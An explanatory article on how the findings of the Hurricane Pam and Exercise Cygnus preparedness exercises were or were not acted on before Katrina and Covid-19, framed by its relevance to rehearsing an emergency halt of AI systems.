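# Pandemic and hurricane exercises whose warnings were not acted on, and what they imply for rehearsing an AI halt

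## What is a preparedness exercise, and how is a finding supposed to become a fix?

A preparedness exercise is a planned rehearsal of an emergency. Governments, hospitals, utilities and companies hold exercises to find out whether their plans, people and equipment would cope with a flood, an epidemic or a power cut. An exercise normally ends with a written report of what worked and what failed, and the organisations that took part are then responsible for fixing the failures.

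Four exercises have become standard examples of that second half failing. Officials rehearsed a hurricane flooding New Orleans (Hurricane Pam, 2004) and an influenza pandemic in the UK (Exercise Cygnus, 2016) and the United States (Crimson Contagion, 2019). Later in 2019, three non-governmental institutions rehearsed a coronavirus pandemic (Event 201). Many of the weaknesses that the exercises exposed were still there when Hurricane Katrina and Covid-19 struck. Anyone who plans to rehearse an AI halt, meaning a deliberate stop to the training or running of AI systems in an emergency, has reason to study these cases, because that rehearsal will also expose gaps that somebody must close before the emergency.

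### Types of exercise

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sets out the American approach in its manual, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), which separates exercises in which people talk from those in which they act.

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a scenario, in person or by video call, without sending out vehicles or opening shelters. A facilitator describes the situation at a given hour, puts problems to the group and then moves the scenario forward in time. The format is cheap and quick to arrange, and according to the Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) it is the usual choice for many British agencies.

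A functional exercise runs in real time, and the players are the staff of real operations centres. Controllers work from a timed list of events and feed each one to the players as a phone call, a report or a request for help, while a separate group of simulators plays everyone outside the room. Evaluators compare what the staff do with what the plan requires. Ambulances and lorries usually stay where they are. If they move, the exercise is full-scale, which is typically the most complex and expensive kind. British planners use "control post" and "command post" exercise to mean roughly what Americans mean by a functional exercise. A guide released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) lists the first term beside the seminar and the table top, and Public Health England (2023) used the second to describe Cygnus.

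Suppose a river town's flood plan says that if the mains power fails, the council will send its emergency generator to the pumping station that keeps the low-lying streets dry. In a tabletop exercise, someone reads out that line of the plan and everyone agrees with it. In a functional exercise, the duty officer has to phone the depot at two in the morning and may find that nobody answers. It would probably take a full-scale exercise, with the generator brought to the pumping station, to discover that its plug does not fit the station's socket.

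How much weight a finding can bear therefore depends partly on the type of exercise that produced it. Patel (2019), in *Public Health Emergency Operations Coordination*, sorted 78 reports on public health emergencies for the US National Academies and put those on tabletop exercises in the low-priority group, reasoning that a tabletop is neither real experience nor a simulation. That is fair for findings about whether a generator will start, but it seems too harsh for findings about who has the authority to do something. Officials at a tabletop can establish in an hour, without moving any vehicles, that none of them has the legal power to close a road.

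Who runs an exercise depends on its scale. British guidance now distinguishes local or regional exercises (Tier 3), exercises led by a single government department (Tier 2) and exercises that involve central government's crisis-management bodies (Tier 1). Public Health England's *Annex B*, the official report on Cygnus, labels that exercise "Tier One". In the United States, states and cities hold their own exercises, and a law passed after Katrina requires FEMA's administrator to run a national programme as well.

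The Cabinet Office wants each exercise to have a director who is responsible for it and signs the report, a planner who designs the exercise, a controller who runs it on the day, and evaluators who judge it. The director can order urgent changes immediately, while the organisations that took part are responsible for slower and more expensive fixes.

### What an exercise produces

Evaluators usually begin with a short debrief before the players go home. They then compare what happened with what should have happened under the plan, and look for the reason for each difference. A finding is a statement that something worked or failed. A gap is a missing capability, legal power, plan or sum of money that a finding identifies. The after-action report (in Britain, the post-exercise report) collects the findings and recommendations. In the American system, it is accompanied by an improvement plan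 that lists corrective actions, which are specific tasks meant to close particular gaps.

Real findings vary in how useful they are, and Patel found that after-action reports differed in quality and detail. The public slides of the *National Level Exercise 2018 After-Action Findings*, from a US rehearsal of a major hurricane on the Mid-Atlantic coast, list thirty findings, many of them praise. One is that two FEMA regions had sought ambulances from the same contract. A reader can see from this what would go wrong in a real storm and roughly how to fix it. Another says only that departments were inconsistent in reporting whether they could keep working. The slides give no owner or deadline for any of the thirty, though FEMA may have assigned them in another document.

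### From finding to fix

Turning a finding into a fix takes five steps: somebody records the gap, somebody becomes its owner, the owner gets the money and legal power to act, people do the work, and a re-test shows that the work succeeded. These steps draw on HSEEP and on the British government's *Lessons Management Best Practice Guidance*, first issued in 2024. Both texts are later than most or all of the four exercises, so they describe what officials now regard as good practice, not rules that the planners of 2004 or 2016 broke.

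Suppose the river town holds its full-scale exercise in March, and the generator's plug does not fit at the pumping station. The British guidance calls for evidence, a root cause and a workable course of action, so a report that says only "generator arrangements need improvement" would be weak. A better one would state that the generator cannot power the station because the water company replaced the switchboard two years ago and nobody told the council. A new socket would solve this year's problem, but the council also needs the company to agree to give notice of the next change. Once the report includes all this, the town has what the guidance calls a "lesson identified".

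The town will have other findings and cannot deal with all of them at once. The British guidance suggests scoring each problem from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to recur and from 1 to 5 for how much harm it would do. In its sample grid, a problem with critical impact goes into the top priority group if its likelihood scores 3 or more. If its likelihood is only "rare", it goes into the second group, alongside a moderate problem that will probably keep recurring. This is sensible for ordinary incidents, but it gives the most serious gaps a lower priority when the catastrophe comes only once in several decades, unless somebody overrides the score. An organisation may also mark a lesson "No Action" and write down its reasons, so a gap can be left open deliberately as well as through neglect.

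The corrective action then needs an owner, the person or body answerable for completing it. Under HSEEP, participants in an after-action meeting try to agree on the actions, the deadlines and who will carry them out. The British guidance notes that the person who spotted a problem may not be the right one to solve it. In the town, the emergency planner wrote the finding, but the council's chief engineer is responsible for the new socket, with a deadline of 30 September. The water company has the separate task of setting up the notice arrangement. If the report had assigned everything to "the council and its partners", each of them could reasonably have waited for the others.

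The engineer now finds that the socket and cable will cost £9,000, which is not in this year's budget, and that the switchboard belongs to the water company, so the council has no right to touch it. The job needs a vote of the finance committee and a signed agreement with the company. An owner can only ask for these things, and the people who can grant them may have had no part in the exercise. Official guidance covers this problem only briefly. HSEEP's chapter on improvement planning deals with obtaining resources in a bullet point. The British text warns that an owner without senior support may struggle to get authority and resources, but it does not explain what to do if that support never comes.

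Once the money and the agreement are in place, an electrician fits the socket, the planner rewrites the page in the flood plan and the depot staff practise connecting the cable. Under HSEEP, every corrective action should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, and organisations should track it until it is complete. An action can meet these criteria without fixing the problem, as HSEEP's own example shows. Responders in the fictional Central City are confused about who does what at a hazardous materials spill, and the corrective action is to hold a seminar, with the planning finished within 90 days. The city could hold the seminar on schedule and record the action as complete while its responders remain as confused as before.

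Only a re-test, meaning a later exercise or check of the same gap, can rule that out. In November the river town's duty crew cuts the mains supply to the pumping station and tries to run the pumps from the generator, but cannot get in because the gate is locked and the only person with a key is on holiday. The council puts a spare key in the depot, and a second attempt in December works. HSEEP covers re-testing in a single sentence, which recommends that organisations have a system for validating corrective actions. The British guidance does better in its model recommendation, which deals with slow approval of public statements in an emergency. It recommends that officials revise the procedure within six weeks, practise it in a small tabletop exercise and then hand it over for testing in the yearly exercises.

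These steps show the difference between a lesson identified and a lesson learned. Under the British definition, a lesson counts as learned only when the organisation has completed the planned work and an evaluation has found it successful, with a measurable change in practice. The town identified its lesson in March but did not learn it until December. Most people would have called it learned by late September, when the socket was on the wall, but the locked gate showed that it was not. The change can still wear off if staff leave, keys go missing or the company replaces the switchboard again, so the guidance recommends further testing long after the original problem has gone.

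Very little in either text compels anyone to follow this process. The British guidance describes itself as non-statutory and non-mandatory, and HSEEP makes each participating organisation responsible for its own timetable. Grants add some pressure. FEMA's notice in the Federal Register (2026) states that certain grant programmes require state, local and tribal governments to submit exercise documents, including the after-action report and improvement plan. As the notice describes it, though, a government could meet this requirement by submitting the documents without fixing any of the gaps.

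### The four exercises and the time that followed

The table gives the dates that the later sections rely on.

| Exercise | Date | Organiser | Scenario | Disaster that followed | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Pam | July 2004 | FEMA and the State of Louisiana, with the contractor IEM | A slow-moving Category 3 hurricane floods New Orleans | Hurricane Katrina, landfall 29 August 2005 | About 13 |
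| Exercise Cygnus | October 2016 | Public Health England, for the Department of Health | Influenza pandemic in the UK | Covid-19, first UK cases confirmed 31 January 2020 | About 39 |
| Crimson Contagion | August 2019 | US Department of Health and Human Services | Influenza pandemic reaching the US from China | Covid-19, first US case confirmed January 2020 | About 5 |
| Event 201 | October 2019 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, World Economic Forum and Gates Foundation | Pandemic of a new coronavirus | Covid-19, first US case confirmed January 2020 | About 3 |

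The four exercises were of different types. Cygnus and the August 2019 stage of Crimson Contagion were functional exercises, in which officials practised their own jobs. Event 201 was a tabletop exercise, and its organisers could publish recommendations but could not make any government responsible for carrying them out.

Pam fits none of the types neatly. FEMA's *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004) presented it as a five-day exercise in which officials from 50 organisations faced a scenario with 120 mph winds and a storm surge over the levees. Its purpose, however, was to write a plan. Planners normally write a plan first and then test it, but according to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of a US Senate committee's report on Katrina, these planners had so little time that they used the scenario to produce the plan. Pam's main product was a draft plan, so a "finding" from Pam is often a task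 or a shortage that the draft revealed.

The interval for Pam runs from the exercise to Katrina's landfall, and the one for Cygnus runs to the morning when *Duncan Selbie's Friday Message* (Selbie, 2020), a bulletin from the head of Public Health England, reported two confirmed patients in England. Both end dates are easy to establish. Event 201 had international participants, so the first US case is only a convenient end point. All four figures overstate the time available for repairs, because most owners can't start work until evaluators have written and agreed their report.

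## What did the 2004 Hurricane Pam exercise warn of, and what was undone when Katrina struck?

The Hurricane Pam exercise, held thirteen months before Hurricane Katrina, came after Louisiana's planners had spent nearly five years trying to get the federal government to pay for the work. In September 1998 Hurricane Georges headed for New Orleans and veered away at the last moment. The city lies in a basin below sea level, so if a storm surge came over the levees, they would hold the water in. In the autumn of 1999 Colonel Michael Brown of the state's emergency office (not the Michael Brown who ran FEMA during Katrina) called together officials from FEMA, the Army Corps of Engineers, the state and its parishes (Louisiana's counties). They worked out what Georges would have done if it had kept coming, and began to draft a request for federal help.

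Brown sent FEMA that request in August 2000 and got no reply, according to the Senate chapter *Hurricane Pam*. A second request in August 2001 led to a contract with the firm URS, which FEMA paid $97,000 to gather information. Fontenot (2006), who was Louisiana's chief planner in those years, recalled in *Preparing for a Catastrophe* that the attacks of 11 September then delayed everything. FEMA headquarters cut off further money in January 2002 and rejected the state's attempt to revive the project that December. In November 2003 the planners briefed John Gordon, a retired general who advised the White House, and he was astonished that no plan existed. Fontenot believed Gordon helped find the money. It came in March 2004, and the planners had to spend it by 30 September, the end of the federal fiscal year.

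In May 2004 FEMA chose the Baton Rouge firm Innovative Emergency Management (IEM) as its contractor. That left 53 days to prepare an exercise that Fontenot estimated would normally take six months to a year. The planners could not delay it any further because the Gulf hurricane season peaks in August and September.

### The scenario

Fontenot wanted to show that a Category 3 hurricane, the middle of the five-step scale, could ruin southeast Louisiana. He asked the National Weather Service for a slow-moving one, modelled on Georges but without the turn. A slow storm builds a higher surge, and most hurricane deaths are drownings. FEMA announced that the simulated storm brought 120 mph winds and up to 20 inches of rain, forced more than a million residents to evacuate and destroyed 500,000 to 600,000 buildings.

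IEM's president, Beriwal (2006), gave the Senate partly different numbers in *Preparing for a Catastrophe*. Her firm had projected 10 to 20 feet of water in New Orleans, 1.1 million people displaced, 233,986 collapsed buildings and 61,290 deaths, many times Katrina's actual death toll. It assumed that only 36 per cent of the 1.9 million residents and tourists, fewer than 700,000 people, would leave before the storm. FEMA's "more than one million" therefore probably includes those who would have to leave afterwards.

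The scenario also covered what would happen to the people who stayed. Hospitals would fill up while their generators ran out of fuel, police and ambulance crews would be victims themselves, and 97 per cent of communications would fail. *A Failure of Initiative*, the House Select Committee's report on Katrina, called the scenario "prescient".

### A workshop that wrote a plan

The five-day main exercise took place at the state's emergency operations centre in Baton Rouge. Each morning more than 300 participants heard a briefing on the day's imaginary weather, followed by IEM's list of what the storm had done, and then split up into separate rooms. Six rooms each had one subject all week: search and rescue, shelter, temporary housing, temporary medical care, schools and debris. Three others had a new subject each day, such as pumping out the city or getting people from the water's edge to a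 shelter. IEM put a facilitator and a note-taker in every room, and each group had to write its portion of the plan before it went home.

The groups based their plans on the numbers. The shelter group, for instance, worked out that the storm would require about 1,000 shelters, open for 100 days. It identified 784 and planned how to find the rest. It also noted that the state could supply the shelters for only the first three to five days, and described how federal and other resources would take over after that.

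On 6 August 2004 IEM delivered a 120-page draft. Beriwal called it a "bridging document", meant to connect the existing parish, state and national plans. Fontenot had hoped for a plan 70 per cent complete. The House Select Committee found diagrams in the draft of makeshift loading docks, showing where to put the pallets, traffic cones and trash bins, but the draft did not name the hospitals or airports that responders would use.

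Nobody formally evaluated the exercise, so no evaluators turned the shortages it revealed into corrective actions with owners and deadlines. Beriwal told the senators that a second phase would have consolidated the drafts and checked whether the resources in them existed (transcript in Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Preparing for a Catastrophe*, 2006). That phase had not begun when Katrina struck.

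### What the smaller budget removed

The planners originally wanted a 14-day exercise on 14 subjects, from evacuation before landfall to rebuilding. FEMA headquarters thought this too expensive. The exercise shrank to eight days, including three days of preliminary talks, and the state dropped six subjects, among them evacuation before landfall.

The people involved consistently explained that other studies and plans already covered evacuation, while hardly anyone had planned for the days after the flood. Wayne Fairley, FEMA's regional head of response operations, said the state felt it had evacuation under control. Beriwal had not objected either, because every hurricane exercise she knew of in southeast Louisiana over the previous 20 to 25 years had dealt only with evacuation. The three preliminary days did cover the period before landfall, but only FEMA and the state took part, and they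 discussed what the state would request and what the federal government would send.

With so little money, leaving evacuation out of Pam was defensible, but it depended on the existing evacuation plans being sound, and there was already evidence that they did not work for everybody. In May 2002, FEMA's regional office had published a summary of a study which found that about 100,000 people in metropolitan New Orleans had no transport. When a senator asked Fairley whether he now wished that Pam had covered evacuation, he said yes.

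### How the follow-up slipped

The planners knew in July 2004 that they would need more sessions, and they eventually held three.

| Workshop | Officials attending | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 16–23 July 2004, Baton Rouge | Over 300 | Rescue, shelter, housing, medical care, schools, debris and shorter sessions on other topics |
| 29 November–3 December 2004, New Orleans | About 100 | Shelter, housing and medical care again |
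| 25–29 July 2005, New Orleans | About 100 | Transport, staging and distribution of supplies; housing again |
| 23–24 August 2005, Carville | About 80 | Medical care again |

The first follow-up should have taken place in September 2004, but FEMA could not find $15,000 for participants' travel. Fontenot explained that FEMA had paid for the project with end-of-year funds, which budget rules did not allow it to spend on travel by federal staff. The Senate committee thought Louisiana shared the blame, since the state could have considered paying such a small sum itself.

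When officials did meet, in late November, they returned to three of the subjects from July. The state had also asked for a second large exercise to cover what the first had missed, including transport, communications, security and feeding. There was no money for it, so the first follow-up on a new subject came in July 2005, a year after the original workshop. IEM delivered the resulting draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before landfall. Officials never got to security, communications, feeding or command and control.

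Some work continued between the workshops. Fontenot had his staff rewrite the state's emergency plan so that each state agency had a federal counterpart, which he considered the most important step. The rewrite also moved responsibility for transport from the National Guard to the state's transportation department. He next wanted to bring the responsible agencies together to find and fill the gaps in the Pam drafts, but before he could do so, he left state service on 31 May 2005 and went to work for IEM. When he left, the new state plan was on its way to the governor for signature.

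FEMA's director, the governor of Louisiana and the mayor of New Orleans did not take part in the exercise. Mark Wallace, who helped design it, told Senate investigators that the governments could have reached binding agreements if those three had been there. Fairley conceded that senior people could have made more decisions on the spot, but thought that those who came could take the findings back to their superiors.

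### What was ready on 29 August 2005

As Katrina approached, officials consulted the drafts. A FEMA briefing on the morning of 27 August predicted that the storm's effects would exceed Pam's. The next night, staff at FEMA's national coordination centre reviewed the Pam plan, and the night manager reported by e-mail that it assigned federal agencies several tasks that the response had not yet addressed.

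Search and rescue was the most developed part of the plan. The workshop had anticipated about 20,000 rescue missions by boat and 1,000 by helicopter, and had designed a command structure with four areas and up to 800 searchers. Participants also devised the "lily pad" method, in which crews take people from rooftops to the nearest dry ground and go straight back for more, while a second group moves the survivors on. Rescuers used the method in Katrina, and Beriwal estimated that boats and helicopters saved between 65,000 and more than 100,000 people. But the second stage failed, and many survivors spent days on patches of dry ground without food or water because no vehicles came for them. The draft included little more about this stage than a statement that the agencies responsible for transport would provide it.

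Buses were short before the storm as well as after it, and the officials at the July 2005 workshop had realised this. According to their notes, transport planning was "less than 10% done" once they counted the buses and the people. Joseph Matthews, who ran the city's emergency office, told them that New Orleans had reserved transit and school buses but did not have enough qualified drivers and had not finished its talks with other bus companies. The group then wrote a timeline that called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be in position 50 hours before landfall. A FEMA transport supervisor at the workshop had suggested 5,000 buses a day, so the number needed was uncertain.

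The timeline assigned the 600 buses to "Local/State/Federal", which left each level of government free to wait for the others. At the hearing, Fairley told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that he had understood the sequence clearly. The parishes would provide what they could, then the state would, and FEMA would make up the difference. Fontenot agreed that responsibility began with the parishes, but said that there would normally be no federal disaster declaration fifty hours before landfall, and that without one FEMA would have no authority to provide buses. Jesse St. Amant, the emergency director of Plaquemines Parish, had raised the same problem at the July workshop and asked for declarations before landfall. Katrina did get a declaration before landfall, but St. Amant would not say whether it came soon enough.

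Fairley said that officials followed the bus plan but that it "was not successful". The Senate committee was harsher in *Hurricane Pam*, saying that every level of government knew how badly it needed buses but none followed through and arranged them. People with cars did far better. Over 1.2 million left in the 48 hours before landfall, helped by a revised "contraflow" scheme, which turns inbound motorway lanes into outbound ones.

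The results for shelter were also mixed. Beriwal's figures show that responders opened 956 shelters, close to the 1,000 in the draft, and that about 60,000 people were in them before landfall, against a projected 55,000. But Scott Wells, a FEMA coordinating officer in Louisiana, told the House Select Committee that after Pam the state and the city had agreed to arrange shelter further north for people with special medical needs. They had not done so, and many ended up in the Superdome, the city's sports stadium. A planning document that Fontenot took to be the city's had already described the stadium as a "refuge of last resort" and put the number of New Orleans households without access to a car at more than 57,000.

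Medical planners had three workshops, the last of which ended five days before the storm. Their main idea was the temporary medical staging area, a large site outside the flood where doctors would sort and treat people brought in by boat. The draft plan named three university campuses. Two of these sites opened during Katrina, and New Orleans airport in effect became the third. Almost 100,000 people passed through two of the sites. The planners had not worked out how to evacuate hospitals and nursing homes already surrounded by water, although Pam's scenario had included overcrowded hospitals with failing generators. An official wrote in an e-mail at 5:30 on the morning of landfall that this planning "was never completed". Floodwater then trapped patients in hospitals and nursing homes, as the planners had feared.

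The July 2005 participants believed they had finished planning the distribution of food, water and ice, and the Louisiana National Guard used some of what it had learned from Pam about handing out supplies. In Jefferson Parish, next to New Orleans, the emergency director Walter Maestri expected FEMA's lorries two or three days after the storm. He told House investigators that no substantial relief arrived until the eleventh day. Maestri had understood Pam as something like a contract, and he said the federal government had broken it. Wells thought the state was at fault because it had promised detailed plans in six areas, including supplies, and had made progress only on medical evacuation. Beriwal held state and local officials responsible for turning the draft into working plans. Each had some interest in their own version of events, but the disagreement suggests that the workshops had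 not settled who was responsible for what. The Select Committee also found that FEMA's managers lacked a clear picture of what people needed and of what was in their own supply chain.

### The officials' defence of Pam

Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* reported that state and local officials defended Pam at the hearing, arguing that ideas from the exercise had reduced both the damage and the loss of life. St. Amant called Pam a success story and said the storm might have killed 100,000 people. After the exercise he had revised his hurricane plans for Plaquemines, and about a month before Katrina the parish delivered an evacuation guide to every home.

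Others described specific ways the exercise had helped. State transport officials credited Pam with much of the improvement in the contraflow scheme, though they had also drawn on earlier hurricanes. State health officials said that the exercise had made them think about evacuating hospitals in a flooded city, and that their unfinished plan was invaluable. Before July 2004 there had been no plan for schooling displaced children. Katrina displaced more than 247,000 pupils, and Beriwal thought the workshops' drafts had helped get them back into classrooms. FEMA's director during Katrina remembered copies of the Pam plan "flying everywhere", and Beriwal quoted a federal official's guess that responders had used almost 75 per cent of it to some degree.

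Several of these witnesses had reasons to praise the exercise. Beriwal's firm had run it, Fontenot had since joined the firm, and St. Amant had lobbied for the funding. But the Senate committee, which severely criticised all of their governments, partly agreed with them. It concluded in its full report, *Hurricane Katrina*, that some officials had used Pam's concepts with some success in critical parts of the response, even though many of Pam's warnings went unheeded.

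The evidence that Pam shaped the response is strongest for the lily pads and the medical staging areas, because both ideas appear in the workshops' drafts and then in the response. It is much weaker for the evacuation. Beriwal estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of residents left, but she gave most of the credit to the weather forecasters and the news media, and Pam had dropped evacuation as a subject anyway. St. Amant's figure of 100,000 deaths cannot be tested.

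### Two hurricane exercises among more than 200

Hurricane exercises like Pam were rare at the time. PBS NewsHour's *Amid Widespread Criticism, Government Prepares for Next Hurricane Season* (2006) found that of more than 200 homeland security exercises listed in 2004, only two concerned hurricanes.

Grant rules explain part of this. After 2001, much of the federal money for local preparedness had to serve a purpose related to terrorism. Alabama took part in about 50 exercises a year, and its officials told House investigators that the restrictions forced almost all of the exercises to have a terrorist scenario, although the state thought natural disasters much more likely. The rules also restricted equipment purchases in New Orleans. According to *A Failure of Initiative*, the city's director of homeland security, Terry Ebbert, asked to buy inexpensive flat-bottomed boats for police and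 firefighters to use in flood rescues, but was refused.

Federal officials replied, with some justification, that much of the spending was useful in any disaster. Evacuation, shelter and emergency communications work in similar ways whatever the cause, and some organisers used a terrorist attack as little more than a pretext for practising them. In July 2005 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that 30 of the 36 capabilities on the department's list for first responders applied to terrorist and other incidents alike. Emergency workers therefore got more relevant practice than one would guess from two exercises in 200. But a drill for a chemical attack in another city could not have revealed that New Orleans had reserved its buses without finding enough drivers. The officials who planned for this particular flood discovered that five weeks before Katrina.

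## What happened to the lessons of the UK's Exercise Cygnus?

The lessons of Exercise Cygnus, the British influenza rehearsal of October 2016, were at first followed up better than those of Hurricane Pam. Evaluators recorded and numbered them, and the prime minister chaired a meeting about them four months after the exercise. Officials then set up a board with a work plan, responsible departments and a deadline of early 2018. When Covid-19 reached the UK two years after that deadline, the board had a draft emergency law nearly ready, but most of the lessons had not been fully addressed.

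### Week seven of an imaginary pandemic

Planners started work on Cygnus in 2014, postponed it because of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, and began again in December 2015. In August 2016 the Department of Health ran a tabletop exercise called Cygnet to prepare the health organisations, and the main exercise followed from 18 to 20 October. More than 950 people took part, according to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020), which dates from July 2017 but was published only after Covid-19 had struck. They came from the Department of Health and 12 other departments, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, the health service, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, each of which brings together the councils, emergency services and health bodies of one area. In *Module 1 report*, Hallett (2024), the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, thought that the exercise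 had involved too few of the people who work on the ground, since only eight of the 42 forums took part.

The scenario opened in the seventh week of an outbreak of "swan flu". The virus would affect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths (an annex to the report puts the figure at about 450,000). The government had ordered a vaccine but had not yet received it. By week seven the virus was everywhere, so participants practised coping with the peak but could not practise stopping the spread.

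Participants worked from their usual offices where possible and communicated by phone and e-mail. The planners built the timetable around four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee, two for officials and two for ministers. On the first day participants decided to consider "population triage", under which hospitals choose patients by their chance of survival instead of by how badly they need treatment. NHS England had a draft proposal for this, but nobody had a strategy for explaining it to the public. While NHS England announced it was suspending all planned surgery, Public Health England repeated its original advice. Health officials also posted a message assuring people that the UK was well prepared for swan flu and had "robust plans in place".

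### Twenty-two lessons

The evaluators thought that British command arrangements were a sound basis for a response, but their central conclusion was that the country's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". They supported this conclusion with four "key learning outcomes" and 22 numbered lessons.

One outcome was that the UK needed a "concept of operations", a single document explaining who does what in a pandemic. The 2011 national strategy came with at least eight other documents, and some of the plans and organisations it mentioned no longer existed. In some places staff relied on colleagues' memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which were being lost as people left. The evaluators also wanted the government to consider legislation that would relax ordinary rules in an emergency, and to find out how the public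 would react to measures such as mass burials, since participants had only made assumptions about that reaction. The remaining outcome was that some services could not "surge", meaning bring in enough extra staff, beds and equipment to meet a sudden rise in demand.

Surge capacity was probably the most serious of the four, because the hospitals' plan for their own shortage depended on spare capacity in social care, which in Britain means help for elderly and disabled people in care homes or their own homes. The NHS intended to free beds through "reverse triage", moving patients out of hospital and into social care. Local responders doubted that the care system could take them. They could not count the places available, because private companies ran much of the sector and it was unclear whether the Department of Health or the department for local government should report the figures. Participants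 in the simulated COBR meetings paid the subject little attention.

Lesson 18 therefore called for a method of measuring social care capacity and named the organisations that should develop it. Lesson 19 called for a study of how to expand that capacity, but didn't name anyone to carry it out. The evaluators' suggestions included signing contracts with hotel chains, reopening closed facilities, buying places from the largest care companies and bringing back recently retired nurses and care workers.

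Officials had heard much of this before. Wales had held its own part of Cygnus in 2014, and the most significant failing it exposed was the capacity of adult care. Hallett found that in September 2016, less than three weeks before the main exercise, members of the Department of Health's board raised concerns about the resilience of a fragmented health and care system. ITV News' *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2023) reported a 2016 warning that "even a moderate pandemic would overrun" the department's arrangements.

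Lessons 5 and 6 recommended further work on population triage and surge plans for hospitals. Under Lesson 21, seven departments were to decide how many excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) the country should be able to manage, and how. The forums had found that only a few people understood the procedures for storing and burying large numbers of bodies.

### Ministers hear the results

On 21 February 2017 Theresa May chaired a meeting of the National Security Council's subcommittee on threats, hazards, resilience and contingencies. Fifteen other senior ministers attended, including Boris Johnson, who was prime minister when Covid-19 arrived. According to the minutes (National Security Council, 2017), Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, told them Exercise Cygnus had identified "shortcomings in response planning".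 Her graphs showed that demand in a severe pandemic might overwhelm health and social care by the fifth week. The worst case was about 750,000 excess deaths. Local planners were expected to be able to manage around 40 per cent of that, but some could not.

Hallett criticised the meeting because nobody there mentioned the central conclusion of Cygnus, that the UK's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. In the ministers' defence, Public Health England did not complete its report until July, and what they heard about hospitals and deaths was alarming. But they heard it as separate problems, and the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, assured them that the NHS was extremely good at responding to emergencies. Hunt drew three lessons from the exercise: doctors should make local clinical decisions without interference from ministers, officials should prepare a pandemic bill,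 and the country should increase its capacity to manage excess deaths. Social care was not one of the three, and the list of actions attached to the minutes does not mention it by name.

At the subcommittee's last meeting, ministers also discussed whether encouraging people without essential jobs to stay at home would slow the virus, and asked officials to consider what "more radical measures" might control transmission.

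### The board and its work plan

In March 2017 officials set up the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, with co-chairs from the Cabinet Office and the Department of Health. The board was badly needed because, according to the terms of reference in the Cabinet Office's *Cross-Government Pandemic Flu Readiness Board (PFRB)* (2017), no group had been responsible for the effects of a pandemic across government since an earlier group ended.

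The board's outline plan from April, which appears in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Cross-Government Pandemic Flu Response Board* (2023), had much of what the follow-up to Pam had lacked. It divided the work into health care, social care, excess deaths, the resilience of other sectors such as energy and food, and common tasks such as the bill and public communications. Beside each product were the initials of one or more departments. Departments had until mid-May to plan their share, the central team would combine the plans by the end of June, and everything was due by early 2018. For social care, the Department of Health and the department for local government were jointly responsible for producing a way of measuring capacity, an estimate of what a pandemic would require, options for expansion and an overall plan. During the exercise, participants had been unsure which of the two should report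 the figures.

The plan left out three matters from the February meeting: keeping non-essential workers at home, planning for pandemics with different characteristics, and the more radical measures to control transmission. Hallett called these important omissions. Without them, the plan was almost entirely about coping with mass illness, and none of the board's tasks would have led it to ask how to prevent that illness.

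The programme was short of staff from early on. In August 2017 Hammond wrote to Mark Sedwill, the National Security Adviser, that the "current key risk to delivery" was pressure on resources in the Department of Health and that too little had been committed to the programme. He wrote this more than a year before Brexit planning interrupted the board's meetings.

Officials nevertheless achieved results in the first year, which they listed in a draft letter to ministers in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Update to the National Security Council* (2018). They had developed options for population triage, drawn up plans for expanding social care, revised the assumptions about staff absence, and tested how well important sectors would cope with that absence. In January and February 2018 the local government department also ran four workshops for more than 70 representatives of the resilience forums.

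The same draft gave ministers estimates of demand in the peak week of a severe pandemic. England would need around 200,000 additional hospital beds and nearly 65,000 critical care beds, which is over 20 times the number of critical care beds normally available. No realistic increase in capacity could have met that demand, which explains why officials had spent so much of the year on triage.

Hunt and David Lidington, the Minister for the Cabinet Office, sent the letter in April 2018. They wrote that much had been achieved but there was more to do to maintain and enhance preparedness "to an acceptable level". Those last four words, which were not in the officials' draft, imply that preparedness was not yet acceptable. The ministers set out another year of work and promised a progress report in early 2019.

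Matt Hancock, who succeeded Hunt in July 2018, told the Inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him and that he had understood that "essentially everything was in hand".

### The year without meetings

By the autumn of 2018 the government was preparing for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union, under the name Operation Yellowhammer. The board postponed its September meeting to 14 November. The Cabinet Office's *Pandemic Flu Readiness Board (PFRB) Minutes* (2018) record that Hammond, the chair, warned members that work on leaving the EU had increased significantly and would keep increasing. She reminded them that giving priority to some tasks should not mean neglecting others.

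But the paper in front of members, the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board's *Work programme forward look* (2018), listed five tasks to delay or pause. One was writing a set of public messages for use across government, which nobody had started. The paper attributed existing delays to both a shortage of resources and the EU work.

The next meeting, due in early January 2019, did not take place. That month Hammond's secretariat told a minister that it was "prioritising no deal preparations from now on". It would continue a few essential activities and pause everything else. In February officials sent a draft strategy for community care to the medical royal colleges for comment, and then the staff responsible moved to EU exit work. The progress report promised to ministers for early 2019 never went out.

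The effects were similar elsewhere in the UK. Scotland's equivalent board did not meet between November 2018 and June 2019. Officials in Northern Ireland paused work on surge guidance for health and social care throughout 2019 and had not resumed it when Covid-19 emerged. In a briefing released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), officials noted that local resilience forums had put no-deal plans first and that their exercise programmes had suffered.

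The UK board finally met again on 27 November 2019. According to the Cabinet Office's *Pandemic Flu Readiness Board (PFRB) Minutes* (2019), its other chair, Emma Reed of the Department of Health and Social Care (formerly the Department of Health), hoped to "re-energize" the programme. A year earlier, officials had described the guidance on excess deaths as a complete final draft, but a progress paper, the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board's *Work Programme Forward Look* (2019), called it a first draft in need of further revision. The board also heard that capacity in some areas was probably well below what the planning assumptions required.

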